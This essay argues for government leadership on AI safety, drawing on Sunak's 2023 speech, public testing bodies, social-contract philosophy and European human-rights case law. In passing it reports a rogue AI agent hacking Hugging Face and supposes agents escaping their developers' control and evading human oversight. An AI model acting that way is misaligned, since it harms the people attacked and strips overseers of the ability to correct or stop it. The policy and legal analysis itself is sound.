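# Why governments should lead on AI safety: the duty to protect citizens, public expertise and the power to convene

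## The question, and the roles governments have taken

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Private companies build the most capable systems, but governments claim a leading role in making them safe, and since 2023 Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body to do so. There are several reasons why governments might lead, rather than the companies themselves, universities or independent auditors, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave most of them in a single speech.

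Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the only people then testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said those organisations compete to build the best models fastest and do not always understand what their models could become capable of, so the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

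Much of the rest was about what the British state had done or would do. It had recruited prominent AI researchers and put £100 million into a taskforce, which Sunak said was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. It would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models and share its work with the world. Britain had also invited other governments, including China's, to the summit, along with companies and civil society groups, because AI "does not respect borders". Sunak proposed that they nominate a panel of experts to report on the state of the science, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. He also expected a reputation for safe AI to bring Britain jobs and investment.

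These arguments support different conclusions. The remark about homework concerns a conflict of interest, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to do the testing. An auditor with no stake in the product would avoid that conflict as well as a ministry would. To conclude that government should do the testing, Sunak also needed his premise about national security. That premise is plausible for weapons and cyberattacks, where judging how much a model helps an attacker depends partly on secret knowledge of what attackers can already do, but it is much weaker for fraud or biased decisions.

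The phrase "power and legitimacy" contains two claims. Power is an ability, such as a state's ability to make law and punish those who break it. Legitimacy, or legitimate authority, is a right to decide for others. A person or body can have either without the other. For example, a company whose software runs in every hospital has considerable power over patients but no right to govern them. Sunak also said that leaders "have a responsibility" to take the risks seriously and to act, which is a claim about what a government owes. The appeal to jobs and investment is a separate matter, since it explains why Britain would want to lead but not why anyone else should follow.

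Sunak then declined to use the power he had just described. The main power that states have and companies lack is to make binding rules, yet Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Sunak cited a presumption in favour of innovation and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for something that lawmakers did not yet understand. His argument from the state's unique power therefore led to a research institute that would depend on the companies' cooperation. Gill (2023) offered a fair defence of this approach in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Gill thought it right to establish the facts before jumping to solutions, though this might frustrate people worried about present harms.

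### The harms, the models and the tests

Most of the harms on Sunak's list are forms of misuse. A terrorist group might use AI to help build a chemical or biological weapon, or criminals might use it for cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation or child sexual abuse. AI can also cause harm by accident. For example, a tool that helps officials decide who receives a benefit may have a bias that its makers never noticed. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it. Sunak called this the most unlikely and extreme case, told his listeners not to lose sleep over it, and noted that some experts think it will never happen.

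Three years later, in October 2026, the British government announced that it was working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that perform complex tasks with little human supervision. It also said it would consider stronger legal protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Such incidents were already happening. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) described how a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,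 calls for global action*, 2026).

Public bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People can use a general-purpose model for many purposes, either directly or as part of another product. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a similar definition from the Act, the EU's main AI law. The same model might draft a letter, find a flaw in a program and explain a chemical reaction, so nobody can infer its dangers from its intended purpose the way they can with a drug or a car.

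Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them, also catch up with the frontier quickly. The AI Security Institute, as Sunak's institute is now called, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous hacking ability that only a few companies can offer today may therefore be available for anyone to download within the year, and a government that discovers it by testing a frontier model has months, at best, to act.

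In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside body access to a model before releasing it. The testers try to find out what the model could do in the wrong hands and how well its safeguards hold, including how far it can help with a cyberattack, whether a determined user can get round its refusals, and whether it tries to evade attempts to control it. They share their findings with the developer and their own government. In the United States, this testing is based on agreements with individual companies, which by May 2026 covered Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing makes people safer only if the developer fixes what the testers find or delays the release, or if a government uses the warning to prepare.

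### Duty and capacity

In a *duty-based justification*, a government must lead because it owes protection to the people under its authority. In a *capacity-based justification*, a government should lead because it can do something useful that others cannot do, or cannot do as well. The two often support the same conclusion, and a speaker can switch between them unnoticed, but one can be sound even if the other is not.

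A state of half a million people with no AI industry may have hospitals that run on software an attacker with a good model could break into. It may also have no government staff able to test a frontier model, and little to offer a developer in return for early access to one. Most states are probably in this position. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count bodies similar to the British institute in only ten other countries. The small state's government still owes its patients the same protection that the British government owes British patients. Since it cannot run the tests, it has to protect them by other means. It can harden the hospitals' systems, set conditions on the AI products they buy, or rely on test results from abroad.

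Apollo Research, one of the private firms that Cavanaugh and Camilleri place in Britain's growing AI testing and assurance industry, has skills that most governments lack. Its owners could leave the field without wronging anyone, provided they honoured their contracts and obeyed the general law. But a government that gave up protecting its citizens against cyberattack would be failing in a duty it owed them.

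The distinction between duty and capacity matters because an objection to one may not be an objection to the other. If someone showed that private auditors test models better than civil servants do, the capacity-based case for a government laboratory would fail. The government would still have a duty to protect, but it could meet that duty through other people's work, as it does when it buys vaccines from a manufacturer. It must still care whether anyone does the work. Similarly, evidence that a public body is slow or badly informed weakens a claim about its capacity, but does not remove the government's duty, which may then require improving the body or giving the task to someone else.

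Every state has a duty to protect its own people. That duty explains why Britain should act for people in Britain, but it does not obviously explain why Britain should lead other countries. Sunak based the case for leading on capacity, saying that AI companies had trusted Britain with access to their models that no other country had. Gill's doubts were also about capacity rather than what the British government owed its citizens. Gill gave Sunak credit for the attempt but wondered whether Britain could lead when the United States, the EU and China were all key players, and whether a country that had not fully worked out its domestic position could shape a global one.

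Even a large country's government can have a duty to protect its citizens from AI it does not control. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, argued that strict domestic limits on developing AI might only delay the same technology's arrival from elsewhere. But they held that preparing a population for the change "falls squarely to domestic governments", through measures such as retraining workers, protecting infrastructure and teaching people to judge AI-generated content. In this respect, Britain is closer to the imaginary small state than Sunak's speech suggested.

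The argument from capacity is also incomplete, because being the best at a task does not give an organization the right to impose its results. If Apollo Research concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish a warning but would have no authority to stop the release. A legislature could give a public body that authority. Because neither duty nor capacity can justify that authority, a complete case for government leadership also needs some account of legitimacy.

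Later official statements have tended to join the two justifications by treating expertise as a means of fulfilling the government's existing duty to protect citizens. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers said that the government had "a responsibility" to use its influence over AI to defend democratic life, and that only countries with a deep understanding of the technology could build the capacity to deliver for their citizens. The AI Security Institute likewise describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". I think this would be the most persuasive version of the case if expertise improved protection by more than spending the same money on something else would, which is an empirical question.

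### Four roles and three public bodies

Governments have taken four main roles in AI safety. As a *protector*, a government makes and enforces binding rules. As a *funder*, it pays for research that others carry out. As an *expert*, it employs people who can test models and advise ministers. As a *convener*, it brings companies and other states together to seek agreement among parties it cannot command.

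The EU AI Office is the clearest example of the protector role. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate models, demand information and changes from the companies that provide them, and apply sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Using these powers also requires staff. The office has more than 125, but Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36.

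Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government, acts mainly as an expert. It tests frontier models before and after release and briefs ministers and allied governments on the results. It also has more than £15 million to fund outside research. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The government changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025 to stress security risks (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). In July 2026 the government announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

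The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST now gives it a longer official name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Federal agencies have been changing their vocabulary since an executive order of 29 September 2026, which NASA cites in an update to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). NIST also charges CAISI, to keep the older name, with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that sits oddly beside testing.

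Heads of government have done most of the convening. Sunak did so at Bletchley, and Burnham wants a G-20 agreement on AI in 2027. In Washington, President Trump met the leaders of the largest American AI companies and then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is meant to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the plan, the government may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Depending on who checks that organisation's work, this could come close to letting companies mark their own homework, which Sunak objected to.

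Governments also move between roles. Britain chose expertise over rules in 2023, but in October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in the Cabinet Office announcement to "legislate wherever necessary". A government's choice of role affects which justification matters most. Only a public authority can bind an unwilling company, so a government that owes protection cannot leave rule-making to others if rules turn out to be necessary. In the other roles, a charitable foundation can pay for research, a private firm can test a model and a university can host a meeting, so a government that wants to lead there has to show what it adds.

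## The duty to protect citizens in political philosophy

Philosophers have long linked a state's power over people to a duty to protect them. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state claims a monopoly of force in its territory and expects the people there to obey its laws.
2. In return, it owes them protection against serious harm.
3. Advanced AI threatens them with serious harm.
4. They cannot protect themselves against that harm.
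5. So the state must act to protect them.

The first premise describes what nearly all states do, and it gives some support to the second. British and American law generally forbid the victim of a cyberattack to break into the attacker's computers, even to recover stolen data. Someone who fears that a nearby laboratory is careless with viruses may not go in and destroy the samples. Both have to turn to the authorities. If the authorities did nothing, the ban on self-help would leave these people worse off in this respect than they would be without a state.

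### Three accounts of the duty

Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Henry Shue each connected government with protection, but they disagreed about what goes wrong when a government fails to protect people.

Hobbes wrote in "Of the Liberty of Subjects", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that "the end of obedience is protection", meaning its purpose. Hobbes argued that people submit to a sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power, to have peace among themselves and defence against enemies. They must obey only while the sovereign can protect them, because no agreement can remove people's right to defend themselves when nobody else can protect them. A prisoner of war may therefore accept the victor as his new sovereign in exchange for his life and liberty.

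Hobbes is a poor source for the premise that governments owe their citizens protection. He makes protection a condition of obedience, which is weaker than a duty to the people who obey. He held that a sovereign cannot treat a subject unjustly, since the subject has authorised everything the sovereign does. His example was King David, who arranged the death of an innocent man, Uriah. Hobbes thought David had wronged God but not Uriah. If a government ignored a warning about an AI system and a thousand people died, Hobbes could say that it had governed badly, but not that it had wronged the dead. It would keep its claim to obedience as long as it could still protect everyone else.

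Hobbes thought that if a sovereign grants subjects a liberty that leaves him unable to provide for their safety, the grant is void unless he openly gives up the sovereignty. On this view, a government that had promised AI companies never to regulate them could ignore the promise once its citizens' safety required regulation.

Locke, writing a generation later, made protection an obligation. He thought people without a government lack a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a judgment. Everyone judges his own case and favours himself, much the same worry Sunak had about companies marking their own homework. People therefore give a government their power to punish wrongs, which it holds in trust to preserve their lives, liberty and possessions. A government that betrays this trust wrongs the people, and they may take the power back. Locke included neglect as well as abuse,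 because he thought a ruler who stops enforcing the law dissolves the government.

The weak point in Locke's theory is consent, because few people have ever agreed to their government's rule. Locke replied that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads consents tacitly. This argument is unconvincing when applied to someone who was born there and has nowhere else to go.

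The American philosopher Henry Shue argued for a duty to protect people that does not depend on their consent. In *Basic Rights*, he argued that physical security is a basic right because nobody can enjoy any other right without it. A woman who faces a beating whenever she tries to vote does not really have the right to vote. For Shue, a right is a justified demand that others guarantee a person's enjoyment of something against standard threats. Others must therefore refrain from attacking her, and someone must also protect her from people who would.

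*Wrong about Rights*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected that such a right would oblige us to defend everyone everywhere, and would make failing to defend someone morally equivalent to attacking them. The second claim does not follow, because a passer-by may have both a duty to pull a stranger out of a pond and a duty not to push him in, and pushing him in is still worse. The first claim is harder to answer. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, accepted much of Shue's case but concluded that it implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that the same argument supports. Shue gives a good reason why people must have protection, but a further argument is needed to show which state must provide it.

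The three accounts differ on the small state with vulnerable hospitals and no experts to test a frontier model. For Hobbes, the state's weakness would matter only if it left people with no reason to obey. For Locke, the state is a trustee and would be at fault only for neglecting precautions it could have taken. For Shue, patients can still demand protection when their own government cannot provide it, so others may have to help.

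### How likely must the harm be?

The incidents at Hugging Face and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions make the third premise easy to accept for cyberattacks. Such attacks are standard threats in Shue's sense because they are serious, no longer unusual, and possible to guard against. It is less clear what a state owes people when the danger is a catastrophe that has never happened.

In 2023, Sunak argued that however uncertain and unlikely the extreme risks from AI were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious", and that many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about them. That is a reason to act, but he gave no probability, so his listeners could not tell how much action it justified.

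Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI-enabled catastrophe kills 60 million people, roughly the population of Italy. That is an average of 6,000 expected deaths a year. Yet a government that spent nothing on prevention would have a 99.95% chance of getting through a five-year term without a catastrophe. One that spent heavily would do only slightly better, and voters could not tell the two apart by their results. If governments neglected prevention for fifty years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 1 in 200.

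Under a *threshold rule*, a state must act when the probability of a serious harm exceeds a fixed level. If that level is 1 in 1,000 a year, the state has no duty to prevent a catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 60 million people. Under an *expected-harm rule*, the state multiplies the probability of a harm by its size and compares the result with the cost of prevention. It would then take the same catastrophe as seriously as a hazard that kills 6,000 people every year. A programme that halved the risk for £3 billion a year would prevent 3,000 expected deaths a year at £1 million each, which the government could compare with what it pays to save lives through road safety or cancer screening.

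The threshold rule is practical because a government that follows it does not have to pursue every frightening story, and companies know in advance when it will intervene. But its results depend on how officials divide up the risks. If ten unrelated dangers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year, all ten fall below the threshold, and a government that examined them one at a time would do nothing about any of them. Yet the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 200 a year, five times the threshold.

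The expected-harm rule avoids this problem but relies heavily on estimates that nobody can check. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths would fall to 600 a year, and if it were 1 in 1,000, they would rise to 60,000. The rule also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone could claim, without any evidence, a one-in-a-million yearly chance that AI kills all eight billion people. That would give 8,000 expected deaths a year, more than in the original example.

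Sixty million deaths in a single year would destroy the hospitals, food supply and government that survivors depend on, whereas the same number spread over 10,000 years would not. This is a reason to give catastrophes more weight than the expected number of deaths suggests, though it does not determine how much more.

A government can reasonably use different standards for different decisions. To investigate a danger, it needs only a credible account of how the harm could come about, because investigation is cheap and improves the estimate. Expected harm is a good guide to how much to spend after that. Before banning a model, a government should want stronger evidence, since a ban imposes certain costs on people who may have done nothing wrong. The case for testing frontier models therefore does not depend on first agreeing how dangerous they are. (Human rights law has its own test for when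 a state must act.)

### Can people protect themselves?

The fourth premise holds mainly for harms that reach people through other people's choices. A patient cannot inspect the hospital's software, and avoiding AI does not protect anyone from a pathogen that someone else used it to design. But people can keep their own software up to date or refuse to use a chatbot, and for some products a clear warning may be all the protection they need.

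To show that the state must step in when individuals cannot protect themselves, the argument also needs the premise that no one else will reliably protect them without the state. A hospital, its insurer or the developer of the AI model might protect a patient, for example. The premise may well be true, but it requires evidence about how these organisations behave. Where they do protect people well, the state's task is to make sure that they continue.

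### Citizens and foreigners

The argument so far covers everyone inside a state's territory, including non-citizens. Locke thought that foreign residents and visitors owe a country obedience while they are in it and receive its protection in return. This exchange is harder to apply to people abroad, but a frontier model can harm them as easily as it can harm the developer's neighbours.

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, pointed out that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens. A government may dam a river at the expense of people downstream, let factories release harmful fumes, and set a low limit on the damages manufacturers must pay, but only if the people harmed are its own citizens. The US Price-Anderson Act, for example, limited the liability of nuclear operators to $560 million. Goodin wrote that if a reactor in Detroit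 had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have limited Canadians to that amount.

This is hard to explain if special ties simply make all our duties stronger. One possible explanation is that a country is like a club, whose members accept burdens from one another in exchange for benefits that outsiders do not receive. But Goodin pointed out that countries do not choose their members this way. They often deny full membership to foreign workers who contribute a great deal, and they include, as most of us think they should, people with severe disabilities who may never contribute more than they receive.

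He proposed instead that a state's duties to its citizens are general duties, owed by everyone to everyone, but assigned to particular states for convenience. He compared this to a lifeguard on a crowded beach. Everybody there has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of people jumped in they would get in one another's way, so it is better to give the job to one person. Citizenship likewise gives each person a particular state as protector. If that state cannot or will not protect them, the responsibility falls back on all the other states.

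This deals with much of the difficulty in Shue's account. No state has to defend everyone everywhere, because most people already have a protector. Nor is a world government needed, as long as the protectors do their work. But many do not, and Goodin thought that in the present world it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to put compatriots first.

Suppose that a company in a large country releases a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals in the small state. As the developer's host, the large country has two possible duties to the patients there. One is not to let activities on its territory harm people elsewhere, as with the factory fumes. The comparison is imperfect, because fumes cross a border by themselves, while a criminal has to misuse the model, and the small state's own doctors may also find the model useful. The comparison fits better when an AI agent escapes its developer's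 control and attacks computers abroad without anyone directing it. Either way, the host could not excuse itself to people abroad by saying that it exposes its own citizens to the same danger, or that its law caps the developer's liability.

The other duty is to help when the patients' own government cannot protect them. Goodin assigned this duty to states collectively and did not say which of them should act, but he also said that circumstances can determine who should act, as when only one person is in a position to save a swimmer. The host has legal power over the developer that the small state lacks. Britain has early access to frontier models, so it may know things the small state does not, and could at least warn it. This gives Britain a duty-based reason to lead beyond its borders. Sunak had called it morally right to share the institute's work with the world, but he appealed to Britain's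 historic role on the international stage, not to what other countries' citizens are owed. Goodin's duty is only to help other countries and carries no right to direct them.

Some philosophers reject Goodin's starting point and hold that we owe more to compatriots simply because they are compatriots, or because compatriots provide one another with security by cooperating under rules the state enforces. Either view could justify a host country in spending more on its own hospitals than on foreign ones, but not in endangering foreign patients to benefit its companies. The duty not to export harm is therefore easier to defend than the duty to help people abroad.

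### When the protector is the danger

A government can also use the duty to protect as an excuse to expand its power. To find people planning attacks with AI, it might require developers to hand over their users' conversations. It might keep test results secret so that criminals cannot learn from them, and so hide its own failures. In the extreme case, it might take control of the most powerful systems.

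*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines, without recommending it, the extreme case in which the American government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project under its own control. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that if the project were not cautious and secure enough, it might damage national security more than leaving development to companies would. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that the project should prepare for situations including the theft of a model, military threats from rivals and "internal power grabs".

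The proposed safeguards include a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. The plan also calls for internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks, and protection for whistleblowers. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. These measures seem better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. A board of AI experts may be good at judging whether a model is safe to train but much worse at judging whether a president intends to misuse it. The plan also makes a division of the project responsible for preparing for internal power grabs, and the people attempting one might already control that division.

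Hobbes's theory makes this problem worse. If a sovereign can never wrong a subject, citizens have no ground for complaint when it spies on them in the name of their safety. Locke thought that no sensible person would agree to such an arrangement. People who take care to protect themselves from polecats and foxes, he wrote, would not feel safer at the mercy of lions. He argued that people give up their power only to be more secure, so a government can have no right to use it against them. It must govern by published laws that apply to everyone, and it may not take their property without the consent of a majority or their representatives. Locke also wanted one group of people to make the laws and another to carry them out. If anyone disputes whether the government has kept its trust, he held that the people are the judge.

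This reply is good in principle but has serious limits in practice, one of which is secrecy. People can hardly judge whether their government is using AI properly if the evidence is classified. Some of it has to be, because a detailed report on how a model helps someone build a weapon would also help people build weapons. Courts and legislators with access to secret material can judge on the public's behalf, but only if they are independent of the officials they supervise.

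Emergencies are another difficulty. Locke accepted that a ruler must sometimes act without legal authority, or even against the law, for the public good, just as someone may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. A fast-moving cyberattack by an AI agent might call for similar action, such as ordering a company to shut down a data centre within minutes. Locke relied on people eventually noticing and objecting if a ruler abused this power. A legislature can do better by deciding in advance who may give such an order, how long it lasts and who reviews it afterwards.

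Locke treated resistance as a last resort and admitted that it would usually come late, because a few victims cannot overturn a settled government and most people tolerate a good deal before they act. Resistance therefore offers little protection to a minority under constant surveillance. It works partly because rulers need soldiers and officials, who may refuse to carry out an order. If AI systems could do much of their work, a ruler would depend less on anyone's cooperation, and resistance would be much less effective.

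Governments have a duty to protect people even though the state itself can endanger them, since a country without effective government would face most of the same AI risks and have fewer ways to deal with them. But because the duty covers serious harm to the people under a government's authority whoever causes it, a government should count the harm its own officials might do when it judges its measures. If a surveillance programme made a cyberattack slightly less likely and political repression much more likely, the duty to protect would not justify it.

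### What a state has to do

With these repairs, the argument supports a duty to take adequate measures against serious AI risks. Whether a measure is adequate depends on the size of the risk, what the state can do, and the harm the measure might cause. Doing nothing about a credible danger would clearly be inadequate, as would continuing to rely on a measure after good evidence that it does not work.

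Within those limits, a government has many options. It may test models itself or rely on other people's tests, and it may spend its money on hospital security instead if that would save more lives. Nothing in Hobbes, Locke, Shue or Goodin shows that Britain needed an AI Safety Institute in 2023, or that it was right to put off regulation. A duty to protect people also does not establish, by itself, when a state may command them. But once a government learns from its tests that a model could disable hospitals, it has to act on the result, for example by warning the hospitals, pressing the developer for a fix or stopping the release.

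## The duty to protect in human rights and constitutional law

In much of Europe, people who think their government failed to protect them can take it to court. Judges then have to answer questions that Hobbes and Locke could leave open, such as how much officials must know about a danger before they are at fault for ignoring it. American constitutional law gives people far fewer grounds for such suits.

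Forty-six countries, including Britain, belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Judges have held that this gives states a *positive obligation*, a legal duty to actively protect a right in addition to the duty not to violate it.

### When the police must step in

The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, formed a disturbing attachment to a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The headmaster spoke to the police about it several times from March 1987. Paget-Lewis changed his surname to Osman, and over the following months someone threw a brick through the family's window, burst their car tyres and smeared excrement on their doorstep. In December Paget-Lewis drove into a van carrying one of Ahmet's friends and, according to the van's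 driver, said he would be "doing life" in a few months. Police went to arrest him ten days later on suspicion of criminal damage, but he was out, and they made little further effort to find him. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father, and after his arrest he asked the police why they had not stopped him.

The judges held that a state violates Article 2 if its authorities "knew or ought to have known at the time" that someone else's crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and failed to take steps within their powers that could reasonably have been expected to prevent the harm.

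The words "ought to have known" mean that officials cannot escape responsibility by failing to ask questions. Britain had argued that only gross dereliction or wilful disregard of duty should count, but the court rejected that standard as too rigid. Officials are still judged on what they knew or should have known "at the time", not in hindsight, and only for risks that were "real and immediate". The victim must also be identifiable, so the police do not have to protect everyone from every possible killer. Nor are they at fault for not taking steps the law did not allow, since suspects have rights too. The court added that the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden", given that resources are limited and people are unpredictable.

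By 17 votes to 3, the judges found no violation of Article 2. The vandalism had not threatened anyone's life, and the police had no evidence that Paget-Lewis was behind it. A psychiatrist had examined him three times without finding him mentally ill. His threats seemed to concern the school's deputy head, whom he also shot and wounded. The family listed steps the police could have taken, such as searching his home, but the judges were not convinced that these would have stopped him. If a year of warnings about one man was not enough to establish a violation, a court applying this test is unlikely to find one where a government had only a general worry about AI.

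The court has since loosened parts of it. *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017) concerned the school siege in Beslan, in which more than 300 people died. Nobody could have identified the victims in advance, but Russian officials had specific intelligence that terrorists planned to attack a school in the area at the start of term. The court found Russia at fault for doing too little in response.

*Kurt v Austria* (2022), a commentary by the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex, describes another change in 2021. An Austrian woman had told the police that her husband had raped her and threatened violence. The authorities barred him from contact, but three days after her report he fatally shot their son at school. The court held that officials who receive such a report must make their own risk assessment and not rely solely on the victim's view. They must also interpret "immediate" in a way that allows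 for violence that comes in cycles and gets worse. The court still found for Austria, by 10 votes to 7, because no real and immediate risk to the boy had been discernible beforehand. 5 Essex explains that the duty is to assess and respond adequately, and that a death does not by itself prove a violation.

### Dangerous activities and general hazards

A different test applies when an activity endangers anyone nearby. The European Court of Human Rights set it out in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul with a slum at its foot. In May 1991, experts appointed by a Turkish court reported that methane from the rotting waste could explode, that the tip had nothing to prevent this, and that people were living fifty metres away. The methane exploded almost two years later, and the resulting landslide of refuse killed 39 people.

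The Turkish government argued that the danger had not been immediate, that Maşallah Öneryıldız had chosen to build his house there illegally, and that nobody could relocate a settlement and a tip overnight. The court still found that Turkey had violated Article 2, because officials must have known about the risk and a system to extract the gas would have been affordable.

The judges held that a state must have rules for dangerous activities that are suited to the level of risk and cover "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". The rules must require everyone concerned to take practical steps to protect people. The state must also let the public find out about the danger and have procedures for detecting faults. Turkey already had safety regulations for rubbish tips, so its main failure was not following them.

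The city ran that tip, whereas private companies build nearly all frontier models. This difference has limited importance because the duty covers any activity that could put life at risk, "whether public or not", according to a summary of the case by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law.

States also have duties when the hazard is natural. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the court found a violation after mudslides killed people in Tyrnauz. Officials had not repaired damaged defences or set up a warning system, despite requests from scientists. However, the court allowed governments more leeway over natural disasters than over dangerous activities, because they have less control over the weather than over an industrial site.

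The United Nations has a similar rule with a wider reach. More than 170 countries are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts, monitors how they carry it out. The committee's *General comment No. 36*, on the right to life, says that states must protect people from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies. The measures must be reasonable and must not impose disproportionate burdens. A state may violate the right even if nobody dies. It must also regulate companies on its territory whose activities foreseeably endanger people abroad, a duty separate from its obligations to other states.

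Several passages in the comment bear on AI. States should, when necessary, have contingency plans for "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". They must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorists and other private groups. And they should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use respects the right to life. The comment does not address civilian AI systems that escape human control. It is also only an interpretation of the treaty. Courts and governments often give the committee's views weight but do not have to follow them.

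The European court considered a global and gradual threat in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women argued that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. By 16 votes to 1, the court found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, and did not rule separately on the right to life. Switzerland had failed to set a carbon budget or any equivalent limit on its emissions, and had missed its own earlier targets. The court held that other countries' higher emissions did not excuse these failures.

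A government that declines to regulate AI because its rivals will build it anyway makes much the same excuse. But the judges stressed that they were adapting the law to the special features of climate change, on which they had decades of assessments from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also rejected the complaints of four individual women, who had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, and let only the association proceed. Someone who fears a future AI catastrophe would have the same trouble showing that the risk affects them in particular.

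### The American exception

Joshua DeShaney was four years old when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, had received reports of abuse for two years. They had briefly taken Joshua into custody, then returned him to his father. The caseworker who visited afterwards recorded more suspicious injuries but did not remove him.

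In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled by 6 votes to 3 that the county had not violated Joshua DeShaney's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his father's abuse. The Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that this limits what the state itself may do and does not guarantee people a minimum level of safety. By contrast, four siblings whom British social workers had left for years in an abusive home won their case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2001.

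Rehnquist accepted that a state must look after people it holds in custody, because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves. He also said that the county had played no part in creating the danger to Joshua. Some lower courts have since held officials liable when their own actions made someone less safe. A person harmed by a model that a federal agency had deployed carelessly might try this argument, but it would not help someone who complained that Congress had never regulated OpenAI.

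American legislators can still create duties by statute. The United States also ratified the international covenant in 1992, but the Senate declared that its main provisions would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation. The United States has never accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The legal duty to protect people is therefore hardest to enforce in the two countries whose companies build most frontier models.

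### Extinction and the precautionary principle

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argued that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accepted that experts disagree about this danger and that nobody knows its probability. They cited a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

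They saw the disagreement as a reason to apply the *precautionary principle*. Governments adopted its best-known version at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under that version, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues quoted an ambassador of Vanuatu, who explained in 1991 why small islands could not wait for certainty about climate change: "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

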